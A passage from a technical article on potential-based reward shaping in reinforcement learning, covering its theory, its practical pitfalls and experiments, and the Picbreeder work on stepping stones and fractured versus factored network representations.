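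The potential therefore has the same effect as v₀, the initial guess at the values that Sutton and Barto recommend using. By the same cancellation, correcting v₀ from experience is equivalent to starting without it and adding shaping rewards with Φ = v₀. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates instead of adding shaping rewards.

Unlike the guess that solved the corridor earlier, which favoured "right" over "left" from the start, a potential that depends only on the state raises or lowers both actions' values equally. The agent therefore has no preference in a new state until it has tried something. Potentials can also depend on the action, but they then shift some actions' values more than others. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the designer has to remove these potentials from the final learned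 values to keep the guarantee.

Wiewiora's result also explains how shaping can slow an agent down without changing the best policy. If the agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the time grows much more slowly in a task without randomness, because each disappointing action makes the untried ones look better.

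The corridor's potential can work very well, but it can also fail. Using it is equivalent to starting the learner's estimates at −10 for position 2, −9 for position 3, and so on. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the greedy Q-learner that succeeded about once in 117,000 attempts without it now always learns to walk right, and at most one run ends on the left before it does.

With α at 0.5, the same learner has a 7 in 8 chance of pacing forever. For example, if it steps from 2 to 3 and back, its estimate for "left" at position 3 rises from −9 to −8.91, so it prefers "left" to the untried "right", which is still at −9. Further pacing raises the estimates towards zero, the true value of pacing in the original task. The learner never tries going right from position 3, so it never discovers that walking to the right end is still the best policy. A potential can therefore leave the best policy unchanged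 without helping the learner find it.

### What happens at the end of a run

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent chooses between two final states, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 100, but the designer has mistakenly given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, it receives a total reward of 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It will choose the first, worse state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

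The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change which behaviour is best, because the agent's actions determine where the run ends. Setting Φ(s_T) to zero removes the problem. Skipping the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough, because the same difference in potential could lie between the states just before the end.

Ng and colleagues had dealt with shaping for steps that start in a goal state, but an agent takes no actions there. Grześ pointed out that the goal's potential matters because it is part of the shaping reward for the step that reaches the goal.

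He also applied the rule to runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. Any state can be the last one in such a run, so the designer has to set a state's potential to zero if the run stops there and can use the normal potential if it continues. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, however, treated their limit of 324 steps as an interruption rather than part of the task, and kept the normal potential in the last state. With γ at 0.99, the leftover term could be at most about 4% of the largest potential.

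Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback when the other potentials are negative. In the corridor, stepping from position 1 into the left end immediately gives the agent 11 in shaping reward, on top of the reward of 1. The discounted shaping reward over the whole run is still only 10, whether the agent goes left or right, but going right spreads it over ten steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar found the same effect in their lava task, where touching lava ended the run. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Without shaping, 22.5% of runs during the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava. The share rose to 53.3% with a potential based on straight-line distance, and to 28.9% with one based on the shortest path around obstacles. Running into lava was never the best policy, because a run that ended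 there collected the same total shaping reward as one that reached the goal. But policy invariance only concerns which policy is best, so a real robot could still be damaged while learning.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for instance by basing it on what the agent has learned. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in that state:

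F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent reached s, and t′ is the time when it reached s′. The terms still cancel because the agent gives back the same amount on leaving a state as it received on entering it.

If the agent enters position 3 when that position's potential is −9, and the designer then changes the potential to −5, the guidance reward for the next step must still use −9. If it used −5, the agent would receive 4 less than it should, and its total guidance reward would depend on which states it was in when the designer changed the potentials.

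Some researchers had assumed that the agent could not converge until the potential did. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge, and they demonstrated this with random potentials that never did. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, because initial estimates cannot reflect later changes. For a single agent under the usual conditions for learning, a changing potential affects how the agent explores but not which policy it eventually learns.

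The proof also doesn't guarantee that every changing potential is safe. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. Their replacement gradually reduces the guidance to zero before training ends.

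### Neural networks, replay buffers and normalised rewards

The theorem concerns the task, so it holds whatever algorithm the designer uses. Replacing a table with a neural network doesn't change which policy is best under the shaped reward, but it does affect whether the agent finds that policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

PPO trains a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the value V(s) of each state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic learns V(s) − Φ(s) instead, the errors that drive learning are the same as without shaping. This difference may be hard to learn if the critic sees only part of the grid but the potential Φ(s) depends on the agent's exact position. In their experiments, the agents saw a small square of cells around themselves.

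When the agent saw five by five cells and had to get past a wall, all ten runs without shaping learned the task. Three of the ten runs with a potential based on the shortest path got stuck in loops and never learned it. This may have happened because negative potentials give the agent a small reward on every step, even when it only turns on the spot. In the failed runs, the agent collected an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77 when it ran out of time, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when it reached the goal.

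To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar penalised staying in place by adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones. Two of ten runs still failed. The loops resemble the Q-learner's pacing in the corridor, but their cause remains unknown.

Adding a constant to the potential can also affect how well agents learn in other tasks, although it doesn't change the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a measurable effect in agents with neural networks.

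A *replay buffer* causes trouble mainly when the potential changes. Many algorithms store past steps with their rewards in such a buffer and learn from them again later. If the potential has changed in the meantime, the stored reward reflects an old version. Bahrpeyma compares what a designer can do about it:

- **Keep the original shaping rewards.** Each one matches the potentials at the time, so Devlin and Kudenko's formula still holds for the original run. But the critic then learns from a mixture of steps with different versions of the potential.
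- **Recalculate both potentials with the current version.** This is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but only until the next change, so the critic's target keeps moving.
- **Recalculate only the potential of the arrival state.** The terms no longer cancel, and neither theorem applies.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares the workable options. The question matters for current methods. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential from a model that judges images, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to justify improving it during training. The method also recalculates stored rewards, but Bahrpeyma could not tell from its description whether it updates one potential or both. Updating both would not by itself prove the guarantee the paper relies on.

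Bahrpeyma also warns about potentials that come from the agent's own value estimates. The reward that trains the critic then depends on the critic, and the proofs do not cover how this feedback behaves in a neural network. A learned potential will not automatically be zero in final states, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

Reward normalisation weakens the guarantee. Many training programs divide each reward by a running estimate of how large rewards usually are. Dividing every reward by the same positive number would be harmless, but the estimate changes during training. The program may divide the shaping reward for entering a state by one number and the matching deduction for leaving it by another, so the two no longer cancel exactly. A large shaping reward also raises the estimate, which shrinks the task reward the agent receives. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping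 rewards separately, and normalising them separately if their relative size matters.

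## Choosing the guidance signal and measuring whether it helps

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks, so this guarantee can't be used to choose between potentials. It also doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best policy. The same learner may find it within two runs under one potential and never under another.

### Three potentials for the corridor

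The potential used for the corridor so far is the negative of the distance to the right end. From position 1, it adds 11 to the reward for stepping into the wrong end and only 1.5 for stepping right.

A better choice is the optimal value V*, the highest return the agent can get from each position. In the corridor, this is 10 × 0.95^(11−x) at position x. A step to the right then earns γV*(x+1) − V*(x), which is zero. The last step also earns zero, because the reward of 10 cancels the potential of position 11. Every step to the left earns a negative reward.

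The table compares these two potentials with a third that equals the position number and, like them, is zero at both ends. It gives the task reward and shaping reward together.

| Step | Minus the distance | Position number | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 into the left end | 12.00 | 0.00 | −4.99 |
| From 1 to 2 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| From 2 to 1 | −0.45 | −1.05 | −0.61 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
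| From 11 into the right end | 11.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

With the optimal value V* as the potential, the greedy Q-learner's estimate for "right" stays at zero at every position, and its estimate for "left" turns negative after one try. It therefore takes at most one wrong step per position and 11 in total, whatever its learning rate. Klassen concludes that designers should try to approximate V*. Knowing V* exactly would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate is often available.

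### Why adding a constant changes learning

The position number is the distance potential plus 12, so both have the same slope and favour the same direction, but they affect the learner very differently. With a learning rate of 0.5, the distance potential left the learner pacing forever seven times out of eight. With the position number, the learner always learned to walk right, and at most one run ended on the left.

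Adding a constant c to every potential except the final ones lowers the reward for each ordinary step by (1 − γ)c and the reward for the last step by c. The discounted sum of these deductions over a complete run is always c, so they don't affect which policy is best, but they change the rewards the agent experiences first. A negative potential gives the agent a small reward for each step in the corridor and a large one for ending the run, wherever it ends, while a positive potential penalizes both.

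By Wiewiora's equivalence, the constant also raises or lowers all the learner's initial estimates. The distance potential sets them far too low, so almost any action the agent tries turns out better than estimated, and the agent stops exploring. A potential of 10 at every position between the ends contains no information about direction, but it also gets the greedy learner to the right end eventually, because each action turns out worse than estimated until the learner has found the best one. If the constant is much too large, the learner takes a long time to bring its estimates down.

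Bahrpeyma recommends treating the constant and the scale of a potential as settings to tune.

### Distance and subgoals on a grid

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. As Klassen describes the setup, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Every step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting.

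An attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, so Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a state as

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in grid steps) / 0.8

Away from the walls, an attempt to move towards the goal then earns about 1 in shaping, which cancels the step penalty and gives a total of about 0. An attempt to move away earns about −2 in total. They also tried half this potential, which is clearly wrong as an estimate and changes the two totals to −0.5 and −1.5. Learners with either potential improved faster than a learner without shaping.

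In this grid task, every true value is negative, so the unshaped learner's initial estimates of zero were too high. It would eventually have found the goal by trying everything, but the distance potential saved time by lowering its estimates for states far from the goal. In the corridor, zero is too low, so the same kind of potential can trap the learner.

For a second task, they added four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the other direction. They used progress through the subgoals instead:

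Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

Here n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is typically halfway to its next subgoal. With t fixed, collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5 and moving between flags earns nothing. This potential and a more finely tuned version both helped.

The state has to record which flags the agent has collected, because otherwise the potential would not be a function of the state. The agent gets the reward for each flag only once, whereas it gets a bonus for reaching a place, such as the bonus at position 3 in the corridor, on every visit.

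### When shaping reduces the experience needed

There is less theory about how much shaping helps than about whether it is safe. Bahrpeyma reviews two main results. Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that is informative about it. When shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. In the corridor, the reward at the right end is ten decisions from the start, but with V* as the potential, the first step already shows which direction is better.

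Gupta and colleagues (2022) added shaped rewards to a learner that explores by seeking novelty, and proved that certain choices of shaping reduce the number of samples it needs. The proof covers only that method and those choices, so it doesn't show that shaping will speed up learning with other potentials or other learners. In 2023, another group found settings where potential-based shaping made performance much worse.

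A good potential also reduces how far ahead the agent must plan. With V* as the potential in the corridor, an agent that maximizes only its next reward still walks right. Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) used this idea to train robots directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. When their value estimate was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

### A humanoid robot learning to run

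Most of these results come from small tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward increased when the robot matched the commanded speeds and decreased when it moved jerkily or used excessive effort.

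The researchers then added three terms for keeping the body upright, the body 0.60 metres high, and the legs symmetrical and straight. In the direct version, the robot received each term's value at every step, while in the potential-based version it received only the change in that value. They trained each version ten times with PPO, along with a version without extra terms, and scored all three by the baseline reward alone.

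Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher scores slightly sooner, but it improved consistency more. The variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. When the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal size, results changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping. With direct shaping, a large weight made the robot pursue the extra term at the expense of running. A strong reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body leans and sways.

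Robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. So shaping can change the gait a robot learns even when it is designed not to affect which gait is best.

However, Jeon and colleagues didn't use the exact formula. Training was unstable with the discount factor in it, so they left it out of the shaping reward and kept 0.99 for learning. What the robot received can be rewritten as

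Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is true potential-based shaping, and the rest is direct shaping at one hundredth of the strength. The experiment therefore compared direct shaping at full strength with a very small amount of it, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover either.

The instability may be another effect of the potential's level. All three potentials were positive, so with the correct formula a robot that improved one from 0.900 to 0.905 would have received a shaping reward of −0.004. The robot acted 100 times a second, and most changes between steps were small. Lowering the potentials by a constant might have solved this without losing the guarantee, but the study didn't test that.

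### Where a potential can come from

A hand-made distance measure takes almost no work to create and is a sensible first attempt when the route to the goal is direct. If walls block the direct route, the designer needs the distance along the path around them, which usually requires a map.

**Subgoals and plans** suit tasks with a known order of stages. Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people to name intermediate states and converted those into a potential, because people find it easier to name a state than to assign a number to every state. If the designer gets the order wrong, the agent will spend its early training on the wrong stage.

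**Demonstrations.** A designer who has recorded a reference trajectory to check the reward can also use it to estimate state values. The return from each recorded state to the end of the run is an estimate of that state's value. In the corridor, a recorded walk to the right end gives exactly V* for positions 2 to 11, but no estimate for position 1. In a large task almost every state is off the recorded path, so the designer needs some way to extend the estimates. Malysheva and colleagues (2018) used video of people moving to build potentials for a simulated two-legged robot confined to two dimensions. The robot learned faster, but Jeon and colleagues note that the speedup depended heavily on the quality of the reference.

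**Learned values.** An agent can use its own value estimates as the potential. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) did this and reported faster training across a set of Atari games. Grześ and Kudenko (2010) had the agent also learn values on a coarser version of the task, where learning is faster because there are fewer states. Neither method requires the designer to know anything about the solution. But the potential can only spread information the agent already has. In the corridor, it would start flat and probably rise first near the left end, which would reinforce the mistake of going left.

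### Advice that is not a potential

People often find it more natural to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down here", than to assign a number to each state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential Φ(s, a) whose changes reproduce such advice. They claimed that this method was safe if the potential started at zero.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) traced the error to the correction that any action-dependent potential requires. The agent has to make this correction with the current potential before it chooses an action, but the original method used the initial potential, which was zero and corrected nothing. Once the agent has learned the potential accurately, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice, so the agent is again rewarded for following it.

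They demonstrated this on a four-cell grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never learned the best policy, even with much more random exploration. Using the current potential fixed that, but good advice then slowed the agent down. Positive advice makes the learned potential increasingly negative, so the correction penalises the actions the adviser recommended.

Their alternative, called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone and influences the choice of action. The agent picks the action with the highest

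Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where A(s, a) estimates how much advice reward will follow and ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a set number of runs. Once ξ reaches zero, the advice has no influence. PIES recovered from the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

The speed of the fade matters, though. On the small grid, the best setting was 50 runs for good advice and 5 for bad advice, but the researchers chose these values after seeing the results. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to try several settings.

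A designer may also want to fade out a potential. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by a shrinking weight w stops the potential terms from cancelling across steps. Bahrpeyma notes that the weight has to be part of the potential, so that the shaping reward at each step is γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight when the agent arrives at s′.

### Learning a potential from the layout of the task

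A program can also work out the distance around obstacles from experience. One approach treats the task as a graph, with states as points and possible moves as links, and looks for a smooth function over it. Tse and Machado (2026), in *DROGO*, train a neural network to learn such a function. The underlying quantity u is the one that minimises

½ Σ P(s, s′)(u(s) − u(s′))² + Σ exp(−r(s)/λ) u(s)²

subject to a constraint that stops u from shrinking to zero everywhere. P(s, s′) is the chance of moving between two states under random actions (averaged over both directions), r(s) is the reward in state s, which is always negative here, and λ sets how strongly rewards matter. The first sum keeps neighbouring states similar. The second makes u small where rewards are very negative.

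The potential is the logarithm of u because u itself is so close to zero in most states that its changes would be negligible. The network learns the logarithm directly, with the value at a chosen final state fixed at zero. The result behaves like a distance to that state in which crossing a bad region counts as travelling a long way.

Tse and Machado tested it with Q-learning on four grid tasks in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid low-reward regions. They compared it with no shaping and with the successor representation, an older method that captures how states connect but ignores rewards. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, before the agent settled on the best return, averaged over ten runs.

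| Task | No shaping | Successor representation | DROGO, from coordinates | DROGO, from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid task | 13.75 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Four rooms | 14.39 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| Grid maze | 71.82 | 15.20 | 6.46 | 7.47 |
| Grid room | Not reached | Not reached | 7.72 | 7.83 |

In the four-room task, agents using DROGO also entered low-reward states about 7 times during training, compared with 130 times for agents using the successor representation and 312 for agents without shaping.

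These figures leave out the 200,000 random moves used to train the network that learned the potential, which is more than the unshaped agent needed to solve any of the first three tasks. Those moves started from states chosen uniformly across the grid, including ones near the goal, so the hardest part of exploration was already done. The method makes most sense when random experience is easy to collect or when the designer will train many agents on the same task.

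The researchers trained the shaped agents on (1 − β)r + βF, with values of β up to 1. When β is below 1, this is ordinary shaping with a rescaled potential. When β is 1, the task reward disappears and every policy has the same return, so the agent can only follow its initial guess.

### Choosing between sources

Bahrpeyma offers a decision guide that starts from the task. If the designer has a trusted formal specification, such as a plan or a list of stages, he recommends deriving the potential from it. If not, and the objective must be preserved, he suggests learned values, corrected novelty bonuses or a hand-made potential. For live human feedback, he prefers advice that influences actions and fades out. When computing power is plentiful and the reward itself is the difficulty, he suggests methods that adjust the guidance based on the task return. For example, Hu and colleagues (2020) learned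 how much weight to give a shaping reward, and their method could ignore a harmful one.

For an ordinary task with sparse rewards, the default is again learned values or corrected novelty bonuses, since they require no knowledge of the solution. The guide ranks methods mainly by their guarantees and what they require, not by how much they speed up learning. In a deceptive task, a designer who knows even roughly where the good solution lies should probably use that knowledge first, because learned values depend on what the agent has already found.

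### Testing whether the guidance helps

The comparison should start with an unshaped agent that has had the same amount of tuning. Tse and Machado searched 12 combinations of settings for each shaped agent, but an unshaped agent has no β, so it has only three combinations to search. Their differences are too large for this to explain, but a gain of a few percent could easily come from extra tuning. A third agent with a constant potential is easy to add. If it does as well as the shaped one, the benefit came from higher or lower initial estimates, not from the guidance.

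Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tests, shaping made three runs in ten fail. With a failure rate of 30%, a designer who trains three agents will see no failures 34% of the time. With ten agents, that falls to about 3%. Designers should count failed runs separately, because an average can hide them.

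The score must be the task reward alone, since each potential shifts the returns by a different constant. In the corridor, an agent stuck on the left has a return of 10.95 under the distance potential, while an agent that has solved the task has a return of 4.30 under the position number. Their task returns, 0.95 and 6.30, rank them correctly.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a different problem, training an agent to cope with the worst of many plausible rewards. They found that a search for the worst reward can waste effort moving between rewards that differ only by a potential. Noise in a limited sample causes this movement, although in theory nothing pushes the search in those directions. They therefore keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards. The same caution applies when a designer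 compares two guidance rewards, since a large numerical difference between them may not change which behaviour is best.

Bahrpeyma also recommends checking for loops that earn the agent reward and for unintended rewards at final states, and testing with deliberately wrong guidance. A designer who trusts the guidance only moderately should know how badly the agent does when the guidance is wrong.

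Finally, the designer should remove the shaping and let the trained agent continue learning from the task reward alone. If performance falls and stays down, the behaviour depended on the guidance. A brief fall is weaker evidence of this, because the agent's estimates still include the shaping. Suppose the corridor agent has learned exact estimates under the distance potential, 16.30 for "right" at position 2 and 15.69 for "left". Without shaping, the target for "right" drops to 14.85, so after a large enough update the agent turns left, even though the task has not changed. Adding Φ(s) to every estimate before removing the shaping prevents this, because the two estimates become 6.30 and 5.69, which are correct for the original task.

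## When resemblance to the goal is the wrong thing to reward

Most guidance rewards require the designer to tell which states are closer to success. This is hard in some tasks because the intermediate solutions that lead to the best one don't look like it. Researchers call these solutions *stepping stones*, and a reward for resembling the goal gives them low scores. Woolley and Stanley (2011) provide the best-known evidence in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, where they tried to recreate pictures that people had bred on a website.

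### Breeding pictures

The website, Picbreeder, opened to the public in 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe how it works in *Picbreeder*. A visitor sees 15 images and picks the ones they like, and the program mutates and combines these to produce the next generation. Visitors can publish an image they are happy with, and anyone else can continue from it. A session that led to a published image lasted about 20 generations on average, but because users built on each other's work, the average image had 151 generations behind it. The site as a whole had no goal, though individual users sometimes did.

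A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each image. For every pixel, it takes the x and y coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns a shade of grey or a colour. Its nodes apply simple functions such as the sine, which creates repeating patterns, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which creates symmetry. A Gaussian of x has the same value at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so a pattern built on it can be the same on the left and right without the network storing both halves.

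An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves these networks. It starts with tiny networks, which in Picbreeder have five connections and one hidden node. Over the generations, it changes the connection strengths, called weights, and occasionally adds a node or a connection. It labels each addition so it can line up matching parts when it combines two parents.

### Turning discoveries into targets

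Woolley and Stanley chose six greyscale images that users had already found and used Picbreeder's software to run automated searches with each image as the goal. They replaced the human chooser with a formula and increased the population from 15 to 150. They ran 20 searches for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, so one run could try 4.5 million images. The users whose successive choices led to the Skull had seen 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100.

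The formula compares the brightness of each of 128 × 128 pixels, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features has the value c in the candidate and t in the target, their difference counts as

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The candidate's fitness is then

f = 1 − E²

where E is the average of d over all features. A run succeeded if f rose above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley write that this corresponds to an average error of 5.75%, but that figure fits the formula only without the square. With the square, an image that was off by 14% on every feature would still pass.

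| Target | Functions / connections, users | Functions / connections, search | Generations, users | Generations, search | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 / 5 | 19.5 / 23.4 | 1 | 3,774 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 / 7 | 20.3 / 26.4 | 12 | 3,500 | 11 |
| Eye | 10 / 16 | 18 / 24 | 12 | 4,840 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 / 12 | – | 5 | – | 0 |
| Butterfly | 25 / 75 | – | 90 | – | 0 |
| Skull | 23 / 57 | – | 74 | – | 0 |

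The figures for the search are averages over successful runs. Even when the search succeeded, it built larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley report two to four times as much structure for Simple and Crescent. The one successful Eye run produced about 1.6 times as much.

They had first checked whether the formula could guide a search at all by giving NEAT the correct network structure for the Simple image, leaving only the five weights to find. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, in a median of 135 generations, so the formula works for tuning five weights. They didn't repeat this check on the harder images, so we don't know whether the Skull runs failed to find the right structure or would have failed even with it.

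### Stepping stones

Woolley and Stanley blame the goal itself. The Skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The user who found the Eye spent about seven generations on images that looked nothing like an eye, and chose them because they were appealing in their own right. A search that rewards resemblance to the target would discard such images in favour of ones that happen to match it slightly better.

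This is why Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity measure could hinder the search. A crude measure might give an image of a dish a passable score by accident, but an accurate one would give it a low score because it looks nothing like a skull, and the search would discard it. In the one successful Eye run, the intermediate images did resemble the target, and the search took 4,840 generations instead of 12.

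Resemblance to the goal is a poor reward here because it is a poor estimate of the optimal value V*. A reward based on V* would favour the dish, but a designer who knew that a dish could lead to a skull would already know much of the route.

Picbreeder's ratings show a similar pattern. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image (0.37 compared with 0.09), so a high rating was some guide to an image's potential. But Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. If the site had kept only its top-rated images, it would have lost the parents of most later ones.

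### Objections to the experiment

Woolley and Stanley picked their targets after users had found them. If users had found a teapot instead of the Skull, the teapot could have been a target. A specific outcome of an undirected process is hard to repeat, just as a shuffled deck almost never comes out in the same order twice. The 74 generations that led to the Skull are therefore not the number usually needed to find a skull. Users had made over 155,000 selections on the site by August 2010, and the Skull was one of thousands of images they published.

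Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They acknowledge that NEAT found the Skull only once, and write that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the image again from scratch. In their view, Picbreeder's real result is that it keeps producing interesting images of some kind, just as nature keeps producing new organisms without repeating old ones. That is a fair way to judge Picbreeder, but it doesn't help a designer whose robot has to reach the refrigerator. The experiment also didn't test whether an undirected search would do better at hitting the same six targets.

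Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) made a fairer comparison. They kept user-evolved images as targets but used a search that preserves many different kinds of solution, and this search matched the images far better than one that rewarded resemblance alone. The result supports the idea that discarding stepping stones was a large part of the problem. It also suggests that a designer can keep the goal while changing how the search selects candidates.

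The automated search also lacked the information that human choosers supplied. When Secretan and colleagues evolved networks with random choices for similar numbers of generations, the images had some structure but resembled nothing familiar. Woolley and Stanley reply that Picbreeder's users were not steering towards distant goals, since those who arrive with a particular image in mind often find the site frustrating. This is a good argument that foresight wasn't essential, but taste may have been. People tend to like symmetry, for example, and may have picked symmetrical images long before anything looked like a skull. Picbreeder is therefore evidence for search guided by a sense of what is interesting, but it doesn't show that unguided search would work.

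*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and Risi, 2026) replaced the human choosers with vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. These models also discovered novel images. To find out which ingredients matter, the paper tested the effects of adding noise to the models' choices and making the models behave differently from one another.

NEAT evolved the Skull in the first place, so it is hard to argue that the algorithm is unsuited to the task. Woolley and Stanley also argue that a better formula for measuring resemblance would not have helped, because no comparison with the finished image can reward ancestors that look nothing like it.

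However, a quirk of their formula may have made things worse. Suppose one candidate is a half-finished copy, with half its features exactly right and the other half off by 0.5, while another is off by 0.25 on every feature. Both have the same average error, but E is 0.46 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so the search ranks the half-finished copy higher. A measure based on squared errors would reverse this ranking.

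Woolley and Stanley attribute the networks' large size to piecemeal construction. In their account, a search for resemblance rewards small local fixes, and each fix adds a little structure. The formula itself may have encouraged this way of building.

The network sizes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Simple image came from generation 1, so its network was as small as NEAT's starting networks, and almost any longer search would end with a larger one. The search also produced networks of about the same size for every target. In the ten runs per target that the paper shows, the final networks averaged 27 connections for the Butterfly and 26 for the Skull, less than half as many as the originals. Since the networks were larger than the originals for simple images and smaller for complex ones, their size probably depended on the search's settings as well as its goal.

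### The same picture from two different networks

Later work looked at the networks' organisation as well as their size. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) found that Picbreeder networks were more modular and hierarchical than chance would predict. In some, a single mutation changed only one part of the image. Images with better-organised networks also tended to have more published descendants.

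In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared three Picbreeder networks with networks that learned the same pictures by gradient descent. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They converted each Picbreeder network into an equivalent one with regular, fully connected layers, then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the image. For the skull picture, the trained network's output looked the same as the original.

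This success limits what the 2011 experiment can prove. Gradient descent was also guided only by resemblance to the target, and it reached both the Skull and the Butterfly. As in the corridor, whether a reward is deceptive depends on the learner. It also depends on the network. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the Skull's original, sparser structure, all three attempts got stuck, although having the right structure had been enough for NEAT to recreate the Simple image.

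Although the two skulls looked the same, the networks that produced them were very different. Each node produces a value for every pixel, so its activity can be viewed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different nodes corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no symmetrical pattern until its final layer.

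Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder kind a *unified factored representation*, in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. In a *fractured entangled representation*, the network stores the same regularity in several disconnected pieces, and features that should be independent affect one another.

Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the Picbreeder networks, one weight changed how far the skull's mouth opened, and another swung an apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorted the image in meaningless ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in causal terms, as two networks that match on everything observed but differ under intervention. The pattern also appeared in networks with more conventional node functions, and when Kumar and colleagues changed random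 combinations of weights instead of one at a time.

They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull did, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture and learned the two sides separately. This also suggests an exception to Woolley and Stanley's claim that no better formula would have helped. A designer who thought to reward symmetry would have favoured an important stepping stone.

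But the networks being compared differ in several ways. The Picbreeder networks had no fixed goal, but they also grew from small networks, evolved by mutation and were selected by people. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much NEAT contributed, but they suspect that the lack of a goal matters more. They cite the oversized networks from 2011 as evidence, though the undersized Butterfly and Skull networks from the same experiment make it less convincing.

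They also suggest that large language models may have fractured representations. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that correct answers alone can't show whether a model uses one method for both or has learned each case separately.

### Better-organised networks with a fixed goal

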